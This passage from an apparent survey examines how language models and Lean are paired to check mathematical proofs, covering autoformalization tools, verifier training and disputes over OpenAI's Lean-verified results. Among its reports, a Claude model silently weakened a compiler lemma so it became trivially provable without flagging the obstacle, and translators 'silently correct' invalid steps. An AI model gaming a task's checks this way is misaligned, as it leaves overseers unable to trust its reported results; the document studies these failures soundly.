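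| Time to translate | 9.5 seconds | 5.8 seconds |
| Time to check | 215 seconds | 130 seconds |

The difference in the first row is about ten of the 1,319 test problems, which could easily be chance. The time savings are too large to be chance, although each average covers a different set of solutions. When the model could retry each failed step up to ten times, 27.9% of the solutions passed. A method that translated whole solutions with the same model reached 25.3% in 64 attempts.

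Hu and colleagues used only correct solutions in this test, so the 72% that still failed after the retries were all false rejections. For the same reason, the test does not measure false acceptances.

Part of the trouble is the prose, though a larger model would surely do better. One solution includes the sentence "Make sure you see why this is the case", which contains no claim that Isabelle could check. The same solution multiplies both sides of a congruence by 7 and explains only in the next sentence why that step is reversible. After Hu and colleagues deleted such remarks and reordered such sentences by hand in 100 number theory solutions, the number that passed in full rose from 6 to 12.

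### A graph of formal lemmas

StepProof lets each step use everything before it, so an automatic prover can skip part of the argument. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a proof that n² leaves remainder 1 on division by 8 when n is odd. The written proof starts with n = 2k + 1, expands this to n² = 4k² + 4k + 1, and factors the result as n² = 4k(k + 1) + 1. With all earlier steps available, the prover derived the third equation directly from the first without using the second, and the code still compiled.

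ProofFlow tries to prevent this with a dependency graph:

1. A model splits the proof into lemmas, records which earlier results each one uses, and writes each lemma as a self-contained statement with its premises.
2. Another model translates each statement into Lean, leaving the proof blank.
3. A prover fills in the proofs. For each lemma, it receives only the premises that the graph lists.

If the prover fails to prove the lemma, it tries to prove the lemma's negation. A proof of the negation means that the original statement is false or imprecise. If both attempts fail, the program attributes the failure to the prover.

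Cabral and colleagues measure the result with ProofScore, which averages the product f × c × d over all steps. A language model sets f between 0 and 1 based on how closely the Lean statement matches the original. The factor c is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. The factor d is 1 if the step depends on the same earlier results as in the original proof, and 0 otherwise.

A Lean statement that had > where the author wrote ≥ scored 0, although it compiled. Another scored 0.67 because it had 2y + x where the author wrote x + 2y. Reordering the terms is harmless, so a ProofScore of 0.5 does not mean that half the steps are wrong. On 200 steps, the automatic faithfulness judgments matched a human expert's with an F1 score of 0.91.

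The test set has 184 undergraduate theorems with proofs. These results use the stronger models, with up to five tries at each stage.

| Method | ProofScore | Proofs that compile in full |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas with the dependency graph | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| Lemmas with all earlier steps available | 0.417 | 35.3% |
| Whole proof at once | 0.279 | 57.1% |
| Step by step, as in StepProof | 0.029 | 11.9% |

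The step-by-step method did slightly better, at 0.046, with a different model. Many of its failures came from inconsistent indentation, which causes errors in Lean, so the score is weak evidence of how well checking one sentence at a time works.

The scoring also gives ProofFlow an advantage over whole-proof translation. A whole proof that fails to compile scores zero, while a set of lemmas gets credit for each one that succeeds. The graph version also receives d = 1 automatically, because Cabral and colleagues assume that it always respects the graph. The best evidence for the graph comes from a measure that does not involve d. The prover completed 74.2% of the steps when given only the listed premises and 68.1% when given everything, apparently because fewer premises make the search easier.

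Translation remains the main obstacle. In the graph version, 38.9% of the steps failed because the Lean statement did not match the original closely enough, and only 5.6% because the prover could not prove the statement. Each proof also took about 32 minutes, compared with four for whole-proof translation.

### Code that compiles but proves something else

The graph controls which premises a lemma may use, but not how the prover derives the conclusion from them. Suppose ProofFlow turns the last line of the faulty proof about 24 into this lemma: if 4 and 6 both divide n³ − 4n, then 24 divides it. The lemma is true, because 4 can divide n³ − 4n only if n is even, and 24 divides n³ − 4n for every even n. The prover could therefore find a valid proof of a step that the author justified with a false rule. The error would show up only if the graph listed the false rule itself as a lemma, which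 the prover could then refute.

In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that ProofFlow does not check whether the proof of a lemma uses the lemma's listed premises. Lean does not check this either, because it treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable.

The main example is Euclid's theorem that a triangle with two equal angles has two equal sides. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal a larger one. A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its mirror image. Lean accepts both proofs, but the shorter one would compile even if Euclid's argument were invalid.

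Mao and colleagues set out five conditions that a faithful formal proof must meet:

- The segments of the original proof, joined in order, make up its whole text.
- Each segment makes one assertion.
- The formal version of every assertion and assumption means the same as the original.
- The formal assertions come in the original order.
- Any result that a segment cites appears in the formal proof before that segment's assertion.

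A script checks the first condition and the last two, and a human expert judges the others. Meeting these conditions still does not guarantee faithfulness, because a formal proof has to fill in details that the author left out and so can never match the text exactly.

Their system, Pistis, produced Lean proofs in this style for the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*. In blind comparisons with earlier formal versions of the first book, reviewers thought Pistis's proofs represented the textbook better 73% of the time. The work also revealed 52 gaps. In one of the two wrong citations, the translation uses a proposition about bisecting an angle to justify bisecting a line. The method depends on an expert's help and so far covers only Euclidean geometry.

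A translation can also hide an error by changing the claim. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*. In one example, they changed a number in a valid step to make the step invalid. The translation model Kimina then declared x to be a whole number instead of a real number. The premises now implied 3ˣ = 5, which no whole number satisfies. A contradiction implies anything, so the wrong conclusion became provable.

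They repeated this test on thousands of steps from human-checked solutions, translating each step before and after the change. If a prover could prove the translation of an invalid step, the translator had probably corrected it. All four models trained specifically for translation often produced provable translations of invalid steps, and those that translated valid steps best did so most often. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2 did so much less. ProofFlow got its best results with a specialized translator from the Goedel family, which was among the models tested.

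One remedy is to check the translation before relying on it. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a checker that scores how well the Lean statement preserves the premises, the conclusion and the direction of the implication. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for students that leaves more of this checking to the user. The tool translates each piece of Lean code back into English and shows the result beside the original sentence. A green mark on a claim means that Lean verified it, but assumptions are always marked green because users may assume whatever they like. A student who writes a false rule as an assumption would get a green mark for it.

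### Sketches with lemmas still to prove

Many systems use the same pairing to find formal proofs. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) set out the basic method. A person or a model drafts a proof in prose. A model then turns the draft into a sketch in Isabelle, with each piece of prose in a comment before its formal counterpart, and an automatic prover fills in the gaps. A draft with errors can still lead to a good sketch, so a finished sketch verifies the theorem but doesn't show that the draft is correct.

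Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Prover 1.5*, trained a model at ByteDance to write such sketches in Lean. A sketch consists of lemmas without proofs and a main proof that combines them. Lean can check the main proof before the lemmas are proved, because the keyword `sorry` makes it accept them provisionally. TLAPS likewise checked a split before the provers worked on its parts.

Their sample sketch shows that a polynomial p that is never negative is a sum of squares. The case p = 0 has its own lemma. Otherwise, the sketch uses these four:

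1. p = h²q for some polynomials h and q, with q positive everywhere.
2. Any polynomial that is positive everywhere is a sum of two squares.
3. If p = h²q and q is a sum of two squares, so is p.
4. A sum of two squares has the form that the theorem asks for.

The main proof separates the two cases and applies the lemmas in order. Nearly all the mathematics is in the first two.

Lean would also accept a useless sketch. The main proof might simply quote a lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem, leaving all the work to that lemma. A language model looks for this trick, which Chen and colleagues call "proof by delegation". It also rejects a sketch if its strategy contradicts the prose proof or if any lemma has one of these faults:

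- It is false.
- It is trivial, or only repeats a premise or the theorem.
- It uses a variable without declaring it, so nobody could prove it separately.
- It is true in ordinary mathematics but false in Lean, which gives undefined expressions a default value. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 for natural numbers.

The judge scores the remaining sketches on how well they fit a good plan and how much easier the lemmas make the problem, and lowers the score if the main proof leaves some lemmas unused. In training, a sketch earned a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it, it had at least three lemmas and its quality score was at least 0.7, and −1 otherwise. Requiring a minimum number of lemmas could encourage padding, as the last lemma in the sample suggests.

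When the system attempts a problem, the prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it disproves one, the system revises the sketch. If it can do neither, the system writes a new prose proof and a new sketch for that lemma alone. The system solved 580 of 660 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The prover on its own solved 359, but the full system searched for up to 53 hours on some problems, so the sketches may not account for the whole difference.

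### Blueprints

Mathematicians plan large Lean projects in much the same way, by writing a blueprint. This is an ordinary mathematical document that links each definition and theorem to its Lean counterpart and records which other results each one depends on. A program turns these records into a graph that shows contributors which lemmas still need a proof. In the usual system, people update the links and progress marks by hand, so the blueprint and the code can become inconsistent.

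*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes this information from the code. The tool finds every earlier result that a Lean proof refers to, and treats a theorem as unfinished if its proof contains `sorry`. When the team converted existing blueprints, they found theorems that nothing used and links missing from the originals.

A graph taken from the code also shows which lemmas a proof actually uses. ProofFlow does not check this. After an AI system proved a lemma for Erdős problem 392, the mathematician Terence Tao noticed that the proof used none of the surrounding lemmas, which revealed that the formal statement was wrong. Lean had accepted the proof because it did prove the statement as written. A reviewer can look for missing links like these in the graph without reading the code.

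Zhu and colleagues also had AI systems write and complete a blueprint for a multivariable version of Taylor's theorem. GPT-5 Pro wrote a proof in prose and a Lean file of unproved lemmas. Aristotle, an automatic prover, proved the lemmas it could, and GPT-5 Pro revised the plan. In the end, only three lemmas remained unproved.

The unproved lemmas all had the same fault. They used Lean's ordinary derivative for a function on an interval, but the proof needed the version that ignores everything outside the interval. GPT-5 Pro did not find the fault, partly because a list of unproved lemmas does not show why they are unproved. A person corrected the statements and proved the lemmas by hand.

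### Training a verifier on Lean's verdicts

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use paired steps only to produce training data. The verifier that they train reads ordinary prose and never sees any Lean. They call the method LeanPRM, and it works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 4.8 receives a theorem in Lean and writes a proof in pairs of sentences and Lean steps. It has one attempt and gets no feedback from Lean, since it would otherwise repair the mistakes that the team wants to collect.
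2. Lean checks the code. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct", and the failed step and all later ones get the label "incorrect".
3. Another model call reads the error message and decides whether the fault lies in the mathematics or only in the code. It can repair the syntax once. It discards the proof if the prose and the code disagree.
4. The verifier trains on the sentences and their labels.

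The team started with about 17,800 theorems. After filtering, the collection contains 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them labeled incorrect, and 152,005 labeled steps, all without human annotation. One of the two main sources supplied mostly correct proofs (94%) and the other mostly incorrect ones (75%), so a verifier could learn to guess the verdict from the type of problem. To prevent this, the team repeated the rarer kind of proof from each source during training until both kinds were equally common.

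In training, 70% of the reward depends on the step labels and 30% on the overall verdict. For a flawed proof, the step reward is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. The verifier therefore gets no step reward for labeling every step correct, and gets one for labeling every step incorrect only if the error is in the first step.

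The team trained one version of the small open model Qwen3-4B on these labels and another on PRM800K, a collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in short solutions. Both versions had the same amount of training. Each test set in the table has its own accuracy measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test set | Before training | Trained on human labels | Trained on Lean labels |
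|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out LeanPRM proofs | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The first row gives the percentage of the 200 held-out proofs for which the verifier labeled every step correctly. These proofs come from the same process as the training data, which favors the Lean-trained version. Its lead on Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench is better evidence because humans labeled those proofs. It is still well behind the large commercial models on both. The practical gain is also smaller than one would expect from the table. When choosing one of 16 solutions to an olympiad problem, the verifier chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice.

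On ProcessBench, a set of solutions with human labels, training on Lean labels brought almost no improvement. PRM800K has an advantage on this test because its solutions resemble the ones in it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of the gap comes from different standards. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, while the Lean labels penalize any step without adequate support. In a longer training run, the number of objections the verifier raised before the true first error rose from 158 to 236 and then 379. This fits their explanation, but nobody has checked whether those objections were reasonable.

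### What a failed Lean step means

A Lean step can fail even when the sentence beside it is sound. One proof in the original pool shows that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. It correctly uses the fact that x − y always divides xᵐ − yᵐ. But the Lean line used the library's theorem in a form that this version of the library did not accept. The step failed, so it and every later step got the label "incorrect".

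To find out how often this happens, the team had Claude Opus 5 read 100 proofs from the pool without seeing their labels and name the first incorrect step, if any. It gave a usable answer for 99. It disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect.

A second audit looked only at the steps where Lean had first failed. Claude Opus 5 judged 30 steps from each of six classes of error. For each step, it assumed that the earlier steps were correct and decided whether the step was true and adequately justified.

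| Class of error | Steps judged sound, of 30 | Share of incorrect proofs in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Faults in the code** | | |
| Rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied library theorem | 26 | 9.2% |
| Other | 26 | 9.5% |
| Tactic that cannot do what the step needs | 23 | 13.4% |
| **Faults in the mathematics** | | |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 | 21.3% |
| Invalid bound in an inequality | 13 | 11.3% |

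The team removed every proof whose first failure was in the code, because most of the steps that failed this way were sound. But Claude Opus 5 also judged 43% of the steps sound in the two mathematical classes in the table, which make up about half of the remaining incorrect proofs. If the unaudited mathematical classes contained no sound steps, about 22% of the remaining incorrect proofs would have a sound step marked as their first error. If those classes had the same share of sound steps as the two in the table, the figure would be 43%. Both estimates are based on 30 steps per class and a single judge, which may have accepted some bad steps.

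Even so, the audits suggest that a pass from Lean is more reliable than a failure. If the code compiles and a model has confirmed that it matches the prose, the proof is very likely sound. But the mathematics may well be correct even when a step fails, so a checker that rejected every proof with a failed step would reject many correct ones. It is better to have a person or another model examine the failed step.

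The same problem affects the held-out proofs. One of them concerns 1,985 numbers with no prime factor above 25. Step 5 shows by induction how to pair up most of them so that the product of each pair is a perfect square. Its Lean code failed, so the step has the label "incorrect". But the argument in the sentence is valid, because each pair uses two numbers and another such pair exists as long as more than 512 remain.

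The real gap is in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Different pairs can have the same root, since 1 × 36 and 4 × 9 both equal 6². Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol marked step 6 as the first error and lost credit for it, while a version of the Lean-trained verifier with longer training marked step 5 and got full credit.

Part of the gain from 48.2 to 74.7 may therefore come from learning to predict where Lean code fails. The improvement on the human-labeled test sets shows that the verifier also learned something about mathematical errors, but Lean may not be the reason for it. PRM800K contains short solutions, not proofs, so the Lean-trained version may have done better because it was trained on proofs. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues could test this by having a language model label the same proofs and training another verifier on those labels.

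## Fully formal proofs and what is left to read

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues use Lean to label sentences and then set the code aside, whereas in a fully formal proof the code is the proof. The kernel checks every inference, so nobody has to read the steps to know that the theorem follows from the axioms. No prose checker offers this guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone still has to decide whether that statement and its definitions express what the mathematician meant.

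### How fast the cost has fallen

For a long time the main objection to formal proofs was the work they took. Thomas Hales and a large team worked from 2003 to 2014 on Flyspeck, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Cosme Llópez reports in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (2026) that agents wrote it in eleven days, working largely autonomously.

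Smaller jobs have become faster too. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took about 96 hours to write a proof, in the proof assistant Rocq, that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Human experts had spent several months on a similar proof for a related stage, but they had to invent the technique, while the model could use their proof as a template.

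A gap in a formal library no longer rules out a formal proof, because agents can write the missing definitions and lemmas. This weakens a common argument for checking prose, also made by Barkallah and colleagues, that formal libraries do not cover enough of modern research. OpenAI's counterexample to the Erdős unit distance conjecture, from May 2026, uses class field theory, an advanced part of number theory that nobody had fully formalized. A complete Lean proof of the counterexample existed by the end of June and is public in plby's repository *Erdos90*. When agents add new definitions, those definitions also need checking.

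Formal proofs also need upkeep. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compiled several older collections with a recent version of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Among the AI-written theorems, 20% of those in a sphere-packing project, 11% in a set of Putnam solutions and 67% in a set of IMO solutions no longer compiled, compared with about 5% in a human project. The proofs are still valid with the versions they were written for, but anyone building on them has to repair them first.

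### Prose and Lean on the same problems

To find out whether models succeed as often in Lean as in prose, someone would have to give one system the same problems in both forms and report every failure. The best-known results of 2026 do not allow this comparison. First Proof's referees graded only solutions in prose. OpenAI published ten results in August, each with both a manuscript and a Lean proof. But *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) points out that OpenAI did not report how many problems the model attempted, so the ten successes do not give a success rate.

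The Lean version of a result sometimes proves less than the written version. OpenAI has released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts, and according to Cosme Llópez, some of the formalizations appear to prove weaker results than the papers claim.

In another example, OpenAI released six papers on December 4 claiming that infinitely many "exotic" four-dimensional spheres exist. An exotic sphere matches the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly, and a single one disproves the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The accepted Lean proof covers one counterexample, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). That settles the conjecture, but the claim about infinitely many spheres still depends on the manuscripts.

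A count of Lean files that compile would therefore overstate success in Lean, unless someone also compared each formal statement with the paper.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Here is a formal version of the earlier theorem that 24 divides n³ − 4n for every even n. ℤ stands for the whole numbers and ℚ for the fractions.

```
def Divides (a b : ℚ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℚ, b = a * k

theorem div24 (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) :
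    Divides 24 (n ^ 3 - 4 * n)
```

The definition in the first line is wrong, although the last two lines look right. It lets the multiplier k be a fraction, so 24 "divides" 7 with k = 7/24. The theorem is then true for every n, odd or even, and Lean would accept a one-line proof that uses no number theory. The kernel is working correctly, because the theorem does follow from the definition.

Kallel and El Louadi list six ways in which a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Five appear here with examples from real projects, and the other comes up in the dispute over Connes's conjecture.

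| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of "for every" and "there is" | Flyspeck bounds a packing's density with an error term that may depend on the packing |
| A substitute for the original claim | Flyspeck states density inside a finite container instead of as a limit |
| A local definition of a standard notion | OpenAI's statement files define many such notions for themselves |
| A narrower range of objects | One of those files defines a property by testing only some of the relevant spaces |
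| An encoding of computation | Another defines its own Turing machines and its own class NP |

In the first example, Hales shows that the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r is at most π/√18 + c/r for some constant c. The intended statement has one c for all packings, while the proved statement allows a different c for each. Similarly, every number is below some bound, but no single bound is above every number. The difference matters little here because, for any single packing, the error c/r still shrinks to zero as the ball grows, so the usual form of the Kepler conjecture follows.

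The fourth example is also less serious than it looks. OpenAI's file on Connes's conjecture defines Kazhdan's property (T), which concerns all the ways a group can act on Hilbert spaces. Lean sorts its objects into levels called universes, and the definition covers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi leave open whether this matters.

For a countable group, it should be enough to test the property on spaces in Lean's lowest universe, because any vector in a larger space, together with its images under the group, generates a subspace small enough to have a copy there. The argument is short, but supplying it requires knowing both the mathematics and how Lean's universes work.

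### Can a machine check the statement?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement captures an informal question. To compare the two mechanically, it would need a formal version of the question. Someone would then have to check that version against the question, and so on, until a person simply judges that a formal statement has the intended meaning.

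A formal proof therefore cannot settle the matter, but a program can still help, because a language model can read the informal question too. A model can translate a formal statement back into English, as in the project to formalize a reference work on mathematical functions. It can also test a definition on cases with known answers, and in the example above it would soon find that 24 "divides" 7. Such checks are fallible, like any whole-proof judge, and the kernel's guarantee does not cover them.

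A model can also cause the mismatch. Part of the compiler proof was supposed to show that a program that runs forever still does so after translation. The usual method gives each program a supply of fuel and uses some up at every step. The claim is that if the original program runs out of a given amount of fuel, the translated program runs out of at least that amount. That claim was false here because the translated program can take fewer steps. For example, one expression takes three steps before translation and two after.

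Claude did not report the obstacle at first. It removed the words "at least as much" from the statement and chose zero as the amount of fuel. Any program runs out of zero fuel immediately, so the new statement was easy to prove and worthless. Paraskevopoulou noticed the change only during the proof of the top-level theorem. Claude later identified the real obstacle and gave a counterexample to the original claim.

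People often discover that a lemma is too weak when a later proof needs the full version. No later proof uses the final theorem, so its statement needs the most careful reading. If an agent may edit the statement while it searches for a proof, someone also has to compare the final statement with the one the agent received.

### OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI organized its August release to make this reading easier. An internal model found the ten results, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Every step of the main results is proved, and the proofs use only Mathlib's three standard axioms.

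Twelve small files in the repository contain the main theorems and the definitions they need, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. Ten large modules contain the proofs. A program called Comparator confirms that the modules prove the theorems in the small files, and it can use a second, independent kernel in case the first has a bug. A reader who trusts these programs can ignore the large modules.

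Kallel and El Louadi measured the files at the end of August. The proofs take up about 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, a ratio of 379 to 1. The table shows three of the statement files and the total.

| Statement file | Size in bytes | Local definitions |
|---|---|---|
| A group that is not sofic | 1,117 | 3 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 7,483 | 22 |
| Closest vector problem | 10,839 | 40 |
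| All twelve files | 56,901 | 218 |

The file on Connes's conjecture is only 223 lines long, but it is hard to check because each local definition has to be compared with the standard one, and few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to do that. Many people have already read the definitions in Mathlib, so Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist. They do not count how many of the 218 have a counterpart there.

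The repository's records describe the development as "agent-reviewed". This description does not mention any specialist reading the statements, though one may have done so.

The number of available readers also limits how many results can get this kind of check. Suppose five people in a subfield can check such statements, each can spare one day a month, and a statement takes two days. They can check 30 statements a year. Better libraries would shorten the work because later statements could reuse definitions that specialists have already agreed on, such as that of property (T). Kallel and El Louadi assume the time per check stays roughly constant, which is probably too pessimistic if agents also help to build those libraries.

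*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 reviews of individual chapters of the release. As of September 10, no confirmed error remained in any of the main results. But the reviews vary in depth, and the audit does not itself reconstruct the proofs.

The most serious reservation concerns the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, for which one reviewer asked for a major revision because the manuscript compresses several analytic steps too much to check. This makes the argument hard to follow, but it is weak evidence against the theorem because the Lean proof has no missing steps. If the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem, the theorem is true even if the written proof has a gap.

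Another objection came from a copying error. A reviewer thought a condition in the chapter on quantum games was reversed. In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol makes the formula refer to the probability of losing, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a formula about the probability of winning. The objection was valid for that formula, and the reviewer withdrew it after seeing the original.

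### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The Lean proofs did not prevent a public dispute over one of the ten results, which concerns Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture. Mathematicians can build a von Neumann algebra from a group. The algebra consists of operators on an infinite-dimensional space, and different groups can have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this cannot happen if one of the groups has property (T) and infinite conjugacy classes (ICC). The ICC condition means that every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹.

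Two small groups show how an algebra can lose information about its group. Both have the four elements 00, 01, 10 and 11. In the first, addition carries as in ordinary binary arithmetic, so 01 + 01 = 10, and any carry past the second digit is dropped. In the second, addition never carries, so 01 + 01 = 00. The groups differ, but the algebra of each is four independent copies of the complex numbers. These are not counterexamples, because finite groups cannot satisfy Connes's conditions.

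OpenAI's construction uses infinitely many arithmetic carries. Zhou (2026) describes the basic pair of groups in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*. Both groups combine a commutative part with the same acting group, which contributes no elements of finite order. In one group, every element of the commutative part gives the identity when added to itself. In the other, some elements give the identity only when four copies are added together. The groups therefore differ, but their algebras are the same. Variations on the construction give an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra.

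A critique published within a day called the result invalid. Its abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) was still quoting on social media on September 13, describes tracing the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean and finding "two independent paths to failure". The critique included its own Lean code, also without `sorry`. According to Kallel and El Louadi, its main objection was that OpenAI's groups fail the ICC condition.

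An OpenAI mathematician publicly rebutted the critique, and other readers found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique looked machine-written, and its author's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Some people asked language models which side was right. When Kallel and El Louadi wrote about the dispute four weeks after the release, they considered it unresolved and took no position on the mathematics.

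They say the open question is whether OpenAI's lemmas about the ICC condition, which cover one class of groups, apply to the groups in the construction. This is the only kind of mismatch on their list that the table above leaves out, but the kernel does settle it. If a lemma did not apply to the groups, the proof would not compile. The formal theorem includes the ICC condition, and Kallel and El Louadi confirm that its definition is standard. A critic who trusts the kernel therefore has to find the fault in another definition, such as the one for property (T) or for the algebra.

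The critique's own Lean code does not change this. Two proofs that Lean accepts can't contradict each other unless Lean's logic or its kernel is faulty. The critique's theorems must therefore either be about different groups or not contradict OpenAI's theorem.

Zhou's paper has since disproved Connes's conjecture with a different counterexample, so the conjecture is false even if someone finds a mistake in OpenAI's definitions. Zhou worked independently, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and Danus, and had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. The counterexample keeps the commutative part and the acting group the same and changes only how the group acts. Lean checked selected parts of the argument, and Zhou checked all of it.

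Zhou's result covers a single pair of groups, so it does not confirm OpenAI's infinite family. Sienicki and Sienicki found one review of that chapter, which judged the main construction sound. The reference site MathWorld already lists the family and one consequence, a negative answer to Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many groups with these properties can share an algebra. The listing does not show how carefully anyone has checked the result.

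A similar episode followed in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found largely by Claude, together with its Lean code. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a supposed debunking that many people shared. In both cases, a published Lean proof made it possible for the public to test the objections, but few readers could do so.

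### The unit distance result

OpenAI's May result was received more smoothly. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangements known were rescaled grids, and mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements that beat this by a power of n.

On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon, Thomas Bloom, Timothy Gowers, Daniel Litt and Will Sawin posted what they called a "short, digested, human-verified version" of the argument. They traced its main ideas to earlier work, and Sawin later supplied an explicit constant. Mathematicians accepted the result within weeks, and the complete Lean proof came afterwards.

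Kallel and El Louadi suggest that formal results should carry a label for how much scrutiny the statement has had:

1. Only the kernel has checked the proof.
2. The statements are in separate files, ready for someone to read.
3. A named expert has read the formal statement.
4. Someone has also argued in print that it matches the original question.

They place the August release at the second level and the May result, in effect, at the fourth, and attribute the different receptions to this gap. But they compare only two cases, and these differ in other ways. The unit distance problem takes one sentence to state, while Connes's conjecture needs several specialized definitions. The five mathematicians must also have had the argument before the announcement, since they published on the same day. A short human version would probably have helped in August too, but it might not have ended the dispute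 as quickly.

A digest also explains why the theorem is true, which a checked statement does not. By November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* had the headline "Mathematicians race to simplify AI proofs".

### How machine-written proofs differ from human ones

Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that AI-written proofs dwell on trivial points and pass quickly over the new and interesting ones. First Proof's organizers found the same. The proofs also often fail to explain how a result relates to earlier work or to give an overview that would help a reader decide whether to keep reading.

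Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and these show the reader where to slow down. Tao calls this "natural friction". A proof that reads equally smoothly throughout lacks this guidance. QED's tags for hard steps restore some of it, although the solver decides which steps to tag.

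Aryal compared the Lean code in 96 projects, chosen at random from OpenAI's library of 524, with the code in Mathlib. One measure is how well a proof avoids repetition. Suppose an argument takes 100 steps with every repetition written out, and 60 if each repeated piece is proved once and then reused. A 90-step version removes 10 of the 40 avoidable steps, or 25%. On this kind of measure, OpenAI's proofs score 31% and Mathlib's 73%. For proofs that call no automatic tactics, the figures are 55% and 86%.

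Stating an intermediate claim separately can shorten a proof that uses it more than once. If a fact takes 20 steps to prove and the argument needs it three times, proving it once saves about 40 steps. A separate claim that is used only once makes the proof slightly longer. In OpenAI's library, 40% of the proofs are longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib.

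The claims can still be useful. Most steps in a proof in Lamport's format are used only once, and their purpose is to let a reader check the argument in small pieces. Aryal's measure shows that the proofs are uneconomical, which may or may not make them harder to follow.

Mathlib is also unusually polished as a standard of comparison, because reviewers shorten and rewrite its proofs before accepting them. So Aryal added two human research projects. The table gives the typical project in each group.

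| | Mathlib | OpenAI | Human research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Unused hypotheses | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.64 |

Only the number of intermediate claims sets OpenAI's proofs apart from both human groups. The other differences probably depend more on editing than on whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

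In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models write prose proofs of all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, in order, using only what came earlier in the book. For each proposition, they compared the definitions, postulates and earlier results that different proofs cite. They measured the overlap between two proofs as the number of shared citations divided by the number of distinct citations in both proofs together. If one proof cites four results, another cites five, and three are the same, the overlap is 3/6, or 0.5.

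The average overlap between separate runs of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 0.68, while the overlap between those runs and Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid was about 0.37. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other foundations, compared with 13% of Heath's. The models' proofs averaged 375 to 702 words, depending on the model, compared with 314 for Heath's.

Li and colleagues conclude that AI has its own style, which they call "building from the ground up". Part of the difference comes from the setup, because the models had to list every result they used, while Euclid often leaves definitions and postulates unstated. About 68% of the Opus proofs followed Euclid's argument and differed only in how finely they cited results, while about 27% took a different route. The figure of 0.68 also comes from comparing a model with itself, and the study had only one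 human version, so it cannot show how much two human authors would differ.

Citing every definition helps a checker such as Sun's agent, which has to list the definitions each step relies on. A mathematician may prefer one reference to a familiar theorem. The checker and the mathematician do not have to read the same proof. Kirchner and colleagues suggested a separate translator for a similar reason, to avoid the legibility tax.

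### Proofs that readers can run

Lean code can also help people understand a proof if they never have to look at the code. *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for undergraduates that links an ordinary proof to a Lean version in the background. As in the paired formats, a model writes the Lean steps in the same order as the prose. The tool then runs those steps on numbers the reader chooses.

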